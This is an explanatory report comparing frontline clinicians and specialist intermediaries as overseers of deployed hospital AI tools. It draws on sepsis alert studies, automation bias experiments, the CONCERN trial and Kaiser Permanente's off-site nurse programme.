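# Should oversight of deployed AI rest with specialist intermediaries or frontline users?

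## What does overseeing a deployed AI system involve, and who could do it?

Human oversight of a deployed AI system means monitoring its outputs, noticing when one is wrong, and doing something about it. Either frontline users or specialist intermediaries can do this. Frontline users, such as ward nurses and emergency doctors, act on AI outputs as part of their main job. Specialist intermediaries are assigned to check, interpret, filter or manage AI systems on those users' behalf. Most of the evidence comparing the two comes from hospitals, because they have run predictive software for years among licensed staff with fairly well-defined powers, and they record what later happens to each patient.

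Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that requires an organisation to name the people who do it, train them and give them a place in its structure. By that definition, catching an error because a colleague happened to overhear it does not count as oversight.

Adam Hart, a nurse in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, was hearing an ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol called for a large, immediate dose of intravenous fluid. Hart examined her, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, and concluded that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse supervising him told him to give it anyway. He refused,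 and a doctor who overheard the argument stepped in. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the doctor ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. An earlier news story, IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids instead. Both accounts seem to rest on Hart's own telling, and the hospital would not comment.

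Neither account settles whether the woman had sepsis, so the flag itself may have been right. The danger lay in the next step, a rule that turned a flag into a large dose of fluid and that, as the charge nurse applied it, made no exception for dialysis patients. Quite a few people could have caught this:

- Whoever tied the flag to the fluid protocol could have written in an exception months earlier.
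- An analyst going through past flags could have noticed dialysis patients among them and asked what treatment they got.
- A specialist reading the chart between the flag and the bedside could have held the alert back or attached a warning, provided the chart already mentioned dialysis (she had only just arrived).
- Hart did catch it, at the bedside, and the doctor had the power to change the treatment.
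- A review afterwards could have fixed the protocol for the next patient.

### Two levels of oversight

Hart and the doctor were doing case-level oversight, which means judging whether one output is right for one case, before or after someone acts on it. The protocol's author, the analyst and the reviewer would have been doing system-level oversight, which means choosing, testing, monitoring, restricting and withdrawing an AI system across all its cases. Gaube and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "real-time" and "systemic" oversight, and add a further layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. In their radiology example, a radiologist who spots a false finding overrides it and corrects that patient's report. A governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. A clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor.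 One person can hold several of these roles, so the radiologist who uses the tool may also report a pattern of errors upwards.

Case-level oversight means checking an output and overriding it if necessary. The checker compares the output with something independent of it, such as the patient, the scan or the notes. Overriding can be burdensome and risky for the person who does it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a hormone specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. Following the tool may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it means the doctor has to write a justification and reassure the patient. If the tool was right, the doctor has also delayed a cancer diagnosis and may be liable. A doctor who privately disagrees with the tool therefore has reasons to follow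 it anyway, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

The system-level list is longer, running from choosing a tool to withdrawing it. A pilot at UC Davis Health in California involved both. In 2023 the hospital gave patients on a bone marrow transplant unit a chest sensor, the BioButton, that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. According to Scientific American, leaders told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding strokes early. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, objected that in such a stroke those three signs change well after slurred speech or trouble waking. After running the device alongside its existing monitors for about a year, the hospital decided against adopting it because its alerts offered no clear advantage. Some of the knowledge relevant to this system-level decision came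 from the ward.

Testing a tool on local data is harder for ward staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital system chooses the score that triggers an alert. At three hospitals around Boston, the model ran without clinicians seeing its scores during 31,951 hospital stays, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. The researchers set the alert threshold at 25, Epic's suggested starting point, and measured performance in two ways.

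The researchers first counted by patient, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.86, where 0.5 is a coin toss. Only 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one. The researchers then counted by prediction, checking each hour whether sepsis followed a recent high score within eight hours, which is closer to what a clinician faces. The AUC fell to 0.62, and 4% of alerts were true, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

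They also tried muting the alert for eight hours after it fired. Hospitals do this to limit alert fatigue, in which staff dismiss warnings because they receive too many of little value. The AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced the later alert that mattered. These results are for the general version of the model, and Tuttle and colleagues expect a version tuned to local patients to do better; an earlier study in four other hospital systems found an AUC by prediction of 0.75 to 0.85. But a nurse who sees only the alerts on her own patients cannot work out these figures or tell whether muting hides useful warnings.

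Someone also has to watch for drift, a change in a system's performance over time as patients, practice or data change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients setting off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. Some of the rise may have been genuine, since the patients who stayed were presumably sicker. Alert counts alone cannot separate sicker patients from a worse model, so someone has to investigate the cause.

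*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends that hospitals keep their own record of which version of an AI tool is running, and reassess the tool when the software, input data, devices or patients change. A doctor who uses the tool can do little of this. As *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) points out, an endoscopist cannot inspect the training data, modify an update or detect drift independently. The review assigns the validation of updates to developers, and local evaluation, monitoring and incident response to hospitals.

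Investigating incidents involves both levels, because the first report usually has to come from someone who saw a single case go wrong. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, argue that such a report needs a named recipient with a duty to respond, and that repeated reports should be able to change how the hospital uses the tool. Otherwise the tool can go on making a mistake that a clinician has already corrected many times.

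### Four arrangements

Hospitals can place the people who do this work in four ways.

- The user checks alone. The nurse or doctor receives the output directly and decides what to make of it. This is the usual form of the clinician in the loop, an arrangement in which a clinician must review an AI output before it affects a patient. According to Toro-Tobon, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review.
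- A specialist filters outputs before users see them. UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* (2022) describes a critical care nurse in a remote centre who watches the patients an AI system has flagged and alerts the nurses on the floor when one is deteriorating.
- A specialist advises users on request. Outputs go straight to the user, who can call someone with a deeper knowledge of the tool. Norway's health directorate recommends something like this in Helsedirektoratet's *Roles and responsibilities*, where experienced "super-users" train and support their colleagues and report faults. One Norwegian hospital trust, Vestre Viken, has appointed radiologists with particular expertise in the AI system that it uses.
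- A specialist manages the system behind the scenes. This person selects, tests, monitors and adjusts the tool, and may never discuss an individual patient. The silent trial in Boston was work of this kind.

The first three arrangements are competing answers to who should do case-level oversight, though a hospital can mix them. The fourth does little for the patient at the moment of decision, so it has to be combined with one of the others. But a hospital that relies on the user's checks alone, with nobody working behind the scenes, leaves most of the system-level tasks undone.

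A team meant to filter alerts can also leave frontline staff to check them all. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives, and that hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every alert. His figure is one nurse's estimate, and Kaiser says that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. Even half would be a far lower share of false alerts than the Boston model produced, but the tools differ, so these numbers don't show that the filtering made the difference.

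### Four conditions

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed a test for clinicians' oversight of AI. According to Duke Health's *Comment* on their work, a clinician's involvement is not meaningful oversight unless the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. The three want hospitals to build in these conditions from procurement to decommissioning, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

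The table gives a rough expectation for each arrangement, reasoned from the shape of the job. None of the entries is a measurement.

| Arrangement | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user checks alone | Knows the patient, seldom the tool | Minutes, shared with other patients | A doctor can overrule; a nurse can often only object | Good for this patient, poor for the tool |
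| A specialist filters outputs before users see them | Knows the tool, sees the patient mostly through the record | Set aside for the task, but each check delays the alert | Can hold an alert back, usually cannot order treatment | Depends on the ward responding |
| A specialist advises users on request | Knows the tool, learns about the patient from the user | Available only when someone calls | Persuasion, unless the hospital grants more | Works through the user |
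| A specialist manages the system behind the scenes | Knows the tool across many cases, no patient in particular | Days or weeks, too slow for the current patient | Can restrict or withdraw the tool, if the hospital grants it | Good for settings, within what the vendor permits |

The commentary's condition in the knowledge column is knowledge of the system, but Hart probably knew very little about how the sepsis model worked and did not need to, because he knew about the catheter. A specialist who understood the model's error rates perfectly could have missed the catheter. Case-level oversight seems to need knowledge of both the system and the case, and specialists are naturally stronger in the first and frontline users in the second.

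Specialists who filter alerts have less time than it may seem. In the Boston data, the model flagged 62% of sepsis cases before onset, with a median warning of two hours, but a quarter of those warnings came 45 minutes or less before onset. A specialist who took half an hour to clear each alert would use up most of the useful time in the most urgent cases. Advice on request works only if the user suspects a problem before calling. It would have suited Hart, who was already suspicious, but it doesn't help a user who finds a wrong output convincing.

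An overseer can have the authority to intervene without being able to. Gaube and colleagues separate whether overseers have the permission and skill to act from whether a workable action exists at that moment. A manager may be allowed to switch off a tool but find that the ward has no safe way of working without it. The filter's authority is unusual because nobody downstream can see a decision to hold back an alert. Even if the alert was true, the ward nurse never learns that there was anything to question.

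Atiku and colleagues add that the conditions have to be judged for each task. A doctor with ten minutes may be well placed to check a one-line risk score but not a discharge summary drawn from weeks of notes. They use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where a reviewer has the duty to check an output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it, and they hold that a serious lack of any one of these can be enough. They studied 64 public Reddit threads, mostly from nursing forums, which can suggest how oversight fails but can't show how often.

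### Authority, jurisdiction and accountability

Authority is the recognised power to stop, change or overrule something. A lifeguard has it when she orders swimmers out of the water and they get out even if they disagree with her about the current. Hart could refuse to give the fluid himself, but he could not change the order. If the doctor had been out of earshot, the charge nurse could presumably have found someone else to carry it out.

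Jurisdiction is an occupation's accepted claim to a kind of work over other occupations that could do it. Many builders could wire a kitchen competently, but the householder calls an electrician and the inspector expects to see an electrician's name on the form.

Accountability means having to answer for a result to an employer, a licensing body or a court. For example, a head teacher answers to parents when a child is hurt on a school trip, even if she wasn't there.

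Authority, accountability and jurisdiction often don't belong to the same people. A nurse can be accountable for what happens to a patient after an alert but lack the authority to set the alert aside. The nurses in Scientific American's reporting were in roughly this position. A data scientist may have the authority to change a threshold that affects thousands of patients without being accountable for any one of them. Jurisdiction over AI oversight is still unsettled. Helsedirektoratet suggests that larger organisations divide the work among operations and IT staff, clinical experts, privacy and legal professionals, information managers and a system owner. Any of the first three groups could reasonably claim the job of checking a sepsis score.

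## How well do frontline users catch AI errors, and what do they see that others miss?

A nurse or doctor who checks an AI output alone may accept a false output because of automation bias, or dismiss a true one because of alert fatigue. Both tendencies grow out of fairly sensible habits.

### How automation bias and alert fatigue arise

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the errors that automation bias can cause into errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, where the clinician does nothing because the AI gave no prompt. A doctor who orders a biopsy because a tool marked a harmless cyst as suspicious has made an error of commission. A nurse who checks on a patient less often because no sepsis alert has fired may be making an error of omission,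 and she has no AI output to question.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, that traced automation bias to how people divide their attention. Checking an output takes time that a clinician could spend on something else, and if a tool has been right fifty times in a row, carefully checking the next output looks like a poor use of five minutes. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, similarly told Michigan Law that people tend to defer to a machine that does a pretty good job over time. So a more accurate tool may well get less scrutiny, and users may miss more of its remaining errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that deference also rises when an output is hard to verify.

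Alert fatigue comes from the opposite experience, a tool that is usually wrong. The Boston sepsis model had 24 false alerts for each true one, so a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 96% of the time. Telling her to take alerts more seriously is unlikely to help much, because her low opinion of them is accurate. Fixing the problem would require raising the alert threshold, improving the model or showing the score less intrusively, and she can't do any of these from the ward.

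One tool can cause both problems. A nurse may ignore sepsis alerts that fire and still feel reassured when no alert fires, even though the Boston model failed to flag 38% of sepsis cases before onset.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in an AI's advice and seeing how many people follow it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with planted errors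 scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the altered set were still sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound ones, the adjusted gap on the three faulty cases would be about 28 points. Using the advice was also optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

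A hospital might also face a tool that works at first and then fails. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 30 qualified doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it less accurate with each block of ten sounds. It classified 90% of the first ten sounds correctly, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

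The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, and participants overrode it more often than not, but there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these unassisted answers stayed roughly level across the four blocks while the same people's final answers got worse. They changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, which made it more accurate than the people checking it.

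Schlicker and colleagues compressed a failure that might take months in a hospital into one sitting. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a further clue that something had broken. That block's result may therefore partly reflect confusion over the pictures.

AI advice can do more good than harm and still cause some errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a language model that searches dermatology textbooks, guidelines and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

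The cases that matter most for oversight are those where the doctor started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Doctors kept their answer in 31 of these 48 cases (65%), which is well short of reliable but also far from blind deference. They might have scored slightly higher by accepting all of CORA's answers, since CORA was right on about seven in eight of the questions that three physicians rated.

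Other studies found an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. A wrong rating on this scale isn't necessarily a missed cancer, so the drop may overstate the clinical harm.

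In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time with correct AI advice and 40.0% with wrong advice. They were somewhat more confident with the tool on, whether or not its advice was right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect among people reading X-rays. AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when correct and lowered it by 4.8 points when incorrect (9.6 among students).

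A trial of lung pathology software gives the most encouraging result. Pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) made 5,264 assessments with AI help and adopted a wrong AI answer to harmful effect in only 12 of them (0.2%). That rate is low largely because the model was wrong in just 120 of the assessments. Still, the pathologists harmfully adopted only one in ten of the AI's errors, a far better result than the mammogram readers'. They were judging tissue, their own specialty, and could presumably check each answer against the slide.

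The planted error rates in the other experiments are unrealistically high, at 30% for mammograms, 50% for the Pakistani doctors and up to 100% for heart sounds. A good tool makes fewer errors, so hospitals using one should expect less total harm than these averages suggest. But frequent errors also give users more chances to grow suspicious, so a clinician who meets one error a month may be less likely to catch it.

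### Training, explanations and other aids

Many proposals for better oversight assume that users would catch more errors if they knew more about AI or could see how it reached its answer. The Pakistani doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. A good deal of the bias remained afterwards, though the trial can't show whether the course reduced it because there was no untrained group. Experience in the clinical task helped the mammogram readers considerably. It made no detectable difference with the heart sounds, although a sample of 48 could easily miss one.

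Explanations have a poor record of helping users catch AI errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. This is unsurprising, because an explanation usually comes from the same system as the answer, and a fluent rationale gives the user another reason to accept a wrong answer.

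Citations look like a better aid, because the user can compare the answer with an independent text. In the CORA study, they worked well when the tool was right. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one 77% of the time if they judged that a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so the questions with misleading citations may also have been harder. Even so, whether users catch an error seems to depend heavily on whether the wrong answer comes with plausible evidence.

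Cognitive forcing, in which clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, did not help either. Schlicker and colleagues found that by the last block of heart sounds, people who had committed first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer at the start scored 65%. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though their unassisted judgement was no worse than before. The researchers tentatively suggest that people blamed themselves for the disagreements because the AI was advertised as 96% accurate. If so, a hospital that wants users to challenge a tool should be careful about how it presents the vendor's figures.

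### The argument that clinicians cannot be the safeguard

Three recent critiques conclude from evidence of this kind that hospitals and regulators rely too heavily on clinicians. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, describes a layered system in which regulators and accrediting bodies review tools centrally, hospitals test them locally, and whoever is treating the patient does the remaining work. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts his example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It worked at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at a single X-ray and the algorithm's verdict would have had little chance of discovering this.

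Price argues that clinicians lack the time to double-check AI answers and often lack the training, since many qualified before medical schools taught anything about AI. He expects the training gap to narrow but doesn't expect automation bias to go away, and the Pakistani trial supports that second prediction. He also points out that there is often no expert available to do the checking. If a tool does work that used to need an ophthalmologist, but is safe only when an ophthalmologist confirms each answer, a clinic without one gains nothing from it.

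While clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants hospitals and regulators to specify what those clinicians are there to do. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from verifying it, and a clinician assigned one shouldn't be responsible for the other by default. He wants hospitals to support the role with onboarding and training, and to monitor how well clinician and tool perform together over time. Small hospitals can't design all this themselves, so he wants academic centres, policymakers and non-governmental organisations to develop shared standards. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test some tools for use with little or no clinician review.

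Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in The BMJ in May 2026, argue that relying on a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It assumes that doctors who are already short of time and attention can also detect an opaque algorithm's errors. They note that regulation varies widely by type of tool. Diagnostic software in radiology is reviewed by regulators as a medical device, but the risk scores that hospitals often develop for their own emergency departments, and the general-purpose language models that primary care doctors may be using, are usually unregulated. So the clinician's check may matter most where nobody else has examined the tool. Their argument implies that developers should take back more of the work of proving safety, under rules that differ by type of tool.

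*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint in The Lancet, makes the most radical of the three critiques. It calls human review more symbolic reassurance than real protection and gives three reasons. First, AI can spread existing inequities on a large scale. Second, a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, will tend to miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Third, clinicians work under constraints that keep them from seriously questioning an output, especially in poorer countries, where one doctor may care for an enormous number of patients.

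They propose three replacements. AI would be one input among several in a clinical discussion, community-owned bodies would have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The power to suspend would fill a gap, since a clinician who overrides one output leaves the tool running for everyone else. Treating AI as one input among several seems less promising by itself, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give it, and the heart-sound participants gave it too much even after forming their own view.

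All three critiques rest on evidence that users often fail. This does not show that specialists would do better, because the experiments did not test specialists on the same task. A pharmacist or data scientist who read the same six cases might also have followed the planted errors.

### What users know that others do not

Participants in the experiments also lacked most of the information a frontline user can get. They saw written cases, images or recordings, which is roughly what the AI had. A clinician at the bedside can examine the patient, as Adam Hart did, ask her a question, phone her daughter, or wait an hour and look again. But the participants also didn't have to deal with interruptions or other patients. It's hard to say which difference matters more.

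Nurses in particular notice changes that the record captures late or not at all. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) give examples in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*: a patient turns paler while needing slightly more oxygen, takes longer to regain blood pressure after being turned in bed, or seems a little less alert than yesterday. These changes might not trigger an alarm based on vital signs, but a nurse's concern is a recognised reason to call a rapid response team, which attends deteriorating patients.

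Even when nurses write such concerns down, other staff rarely read them. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, paper charts let a nurse circle a worrying value in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front. Electronic records offer nothing that stands out in the same way. A specialist overseeing an AI system through the record would therefore find much of what the nurse knows missing or buried.

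Users also know what an output means for a particular patient. In *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians should remain responsible for weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk on her behalf, however accurate AI becomes (reported in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). A tool can correctly flag a nodule as suspicious when a biopsy would still be wrong for a frail patient who wouldn't want treatment. Patients seem to want this kind of judgement. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary.

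Frontline users can also act at once. A nurse who doubts an order can hold the drug while she calls the doctor. A remote specialist with the same doubt must first reach someone on the ward, who may be busy with another patient.

### The CONCERN trial

The best evidence for the value of frontline knowledge comes from a trial of CONCERN, a warning system that draws on nurses' knowledge to predict whether a hospital patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. It was built by a team led from Columbia University. Most early warning systems rely on vital signs and laboratory results, but CONCERN uses patterns in how nurses document their work, including how often and when they assess a patient. Worried nurses tend to check more often and write more than the rules require, and the model uses this extra attention as a signal. Rossetti and colleagues trained it on data from 217,166 hospital stays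 between 2015 and 2019, and they report that it can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other systems.

The trial took place in four hospitals belonging to two health systems in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to use CONCERN and another 37 to usual care. Each health system ran the trial for a year, one starting in October 2020 and the other in October 2021. In the CONCERN units, every nurse and prescriber on a patient's team saw a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the main list, which CONCERN updated hourly. Clicking the icon showed the details behind the prediction. The icon didn't interrupt anyone's work, which may have limited alert fatigue, although the trial didn't compare it with a more intrusive alert. Hospital policies on when to escalate care stayed the same in both groups.

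The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 of them in the CONCERN group. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. Patients in the CONCERN group had a 35.6% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Clinician gives death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more frequent. Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days showed no clear difference. Average stays fell from 172.7 to 157.9 hours. The paper reports this as an 11.2% reduction, but its averages work out to about 8.6%.

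The extra transfers probably explain part of the benefit, since patients who reach intensive care early tend to do better. They may also have left more deaths uncounted in the CONCERN units. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so it did not count deaths in intensive care after an unplanned transfer. This is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because in the raw numbers those units had about 58 more transfers than the usual-care rate would predict and about 133 fewer counted deaths. But the reduction in all hospital deaths could well be smaller than 35.6%. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and nurses in other countries may document their work differently.

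Nature Medicine published the results in April 2025. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, lead author Sarah Rossetti said the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. On this account, the nurses had often noticed the problem already, and the icon showed their concern to doctors who could order treatment. The escalation rules gave nurses no new authority, but the whole team could see the red icon, which may have made the nurses harder to ignore.

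The CONCERN trial didn't measure whether users catch the warning tool's errors, though. The published results don't include how often a red icon was a false alarm, how often a green one was falsely reassuring, or what staff did in either case. The comparison group had no CONCERN score, so the trial also can't show whether displaying scores directly to ward staff works better than sending them to a specialist, as Kaiser Permanente does with its central nursing team. The trial does support the narrower claim that ward staff can act on a useful score well enough to improve patients' outcomes without anyone filtering it first.

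One risk is that nurses come to trust a green icon and check those patients less. They would then also document less, and the model could count the missing entries as further evidence that the patients were well. The trial showed no sign of this, but a year may be too short for such a habit to form.

### Which errors users can catch

Frontline users are most likely to catch an AI error when something at the bedside contradicts the output, such as a catheter, slurred speech or a patient who looks much sicker than her score. The evidence comes from individual accounts and from what nurses have been shown to notice, and none of these studies measured how often users catch errors. Users also need the authority to act on what they notice, which Hart only partly had.

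When users have the same information as the AI, their success at catching its errors seems to depend on how well they can judge the case themselves. The pathologists did well, the dermatologists kept a correct initial judgement about two-thirds of the time, and inexperienced mammogram readers mostly followed the AI's wrong suggestions. Most of the dermatologists who saw an error presented with plausible evidence missed it.

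Missing information is harder to catch, because the user has nothing to react to. For example, AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* points out that the clinician reviewing the note must spot omissions and shifts of emphasis that the text may not reveal. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the appointment might notice that it leaves out the patient's chest pain, but by the end of a long clinic she may not remember which patient mentioned it.

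Any one user is least likely to catch errors that show up only across many patients. Every participant in the heart-sound study watched the AI go from 90% right to entirely wrong within 40 cases. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that it had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes. Real drift would usually be slower and smaller. Suppose a tool's error rate rises from 5% to 10% over a year, and a doctor uses it ten times a week. She would go from seeing one error every two weeks to one a week and would recognise only some of them, while her colleagues would each see different errors.

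Testing before deployment doesn't remove the problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) describes a study of models that predict death in hospital, based on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. Repeatedly testing a model on held-back portions of the same data, a standard validation method, poorly predicted the models' long-term performance.

A tool that works worse for one group of patients can escape notice in much the same way, since one doctor may see only a few members of that group in a month. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, adds that such failures fall outside the usual channels for reporting harm, which deal mainly with injuries to specific patients. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to find these failures, using monitoring tools that track changes across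 all patients and within subgroups. They would still want clinicians' input, because a monitoring tool can show that a group's results have changed without showing why.

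## What happened when specialists were placed between an AI system and its users?

A few hospitals have put nurses, doctors or pharmacists between a prediction and the staff who treat the patient, and have published the results. These range from a sizeable fall in deaths to no detectable benefit.

### Kaiser Permanente's off-site nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses a tool called the Advance Alert Monitor in its northern California hospitals. It predicts which ward patients will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe the route that an alert takes:

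1. Every hour, a statistical model scores each ward patient using laboratory results, vital signs, neurological status, other illnesses and time in hospital. A predicted risk of 8% or more triggers an alert.
2. A specially trained nurse working off-site receives the alert and reads the patient's chart. Ward staff do not see the score.
3. If the chart suggests that the patient needs attention, the off-site nurse calls a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor.
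4. The doctor decides what to do, which may mean a transfer to intensive care, an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
5. The off-site nurse keeps following the patient and checks that the hospital sticks to the programme's procedures.

The model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations. The off-site nurses work from the alerts, so they can discard false ones but can do little about the deteriorations the model misses. Ward staff don't see low scores that could reassure them, although they might come to find a phone that doesn't ring reassuring in the same way.

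Kaiser hides the scores from bedside staff to prevent alert fatigue. In Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020), Escobar explains that trained nurses sort the alerts so that bedside staff aren't interrupted unnecessarily. At first, starting in November 2013, clinicians at two pilot hospitals could see the scores on a dashboard that updated every six hours. Kaiser then switched to hourly scores and off-site nurses before extending the programme to its other 19 hospitals in the region.

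Those 19 hospitals started the programme at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. This let Escobar and colleagues compare patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals running the programme (15,487 hospital stays) with patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that had not yet started it (28,462 stays). Within 30 days of the real or hypothetical alert, 15.8% of the programme patients and 20.4% of the comparison patients died. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other differences, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimate that the programme avoided about three deaths for every 1,000 eligible ward patients. The raw death rate was lower at all 19 hospitals after the programme started.

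This is fairly strong evidence that something in the programme worked, though weaker than a randomised trial would give. The order in which hospitals received the programme was random for only the first three and depended on logistics for the rest. The analysis also counted patients with missing or incomplete follow-up as survivors, which may have made the programme look slightly more effective than it was, because every hospital had it by the last month of the study.

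The off-site nurses' contribution is much harder to determine. The comparison patients had no alerts, so the 16% reduction reflects the combined effect of the model, the chart review and everything that happened afterwards. Hospitals in the programme also had rapid response nurses on duty around the clock with no regular patients, and they trained their staff in standard procedures for rescue and palliative care. A hospital that sent the same alerts straight to rapid response nurses like these might have done equally well.

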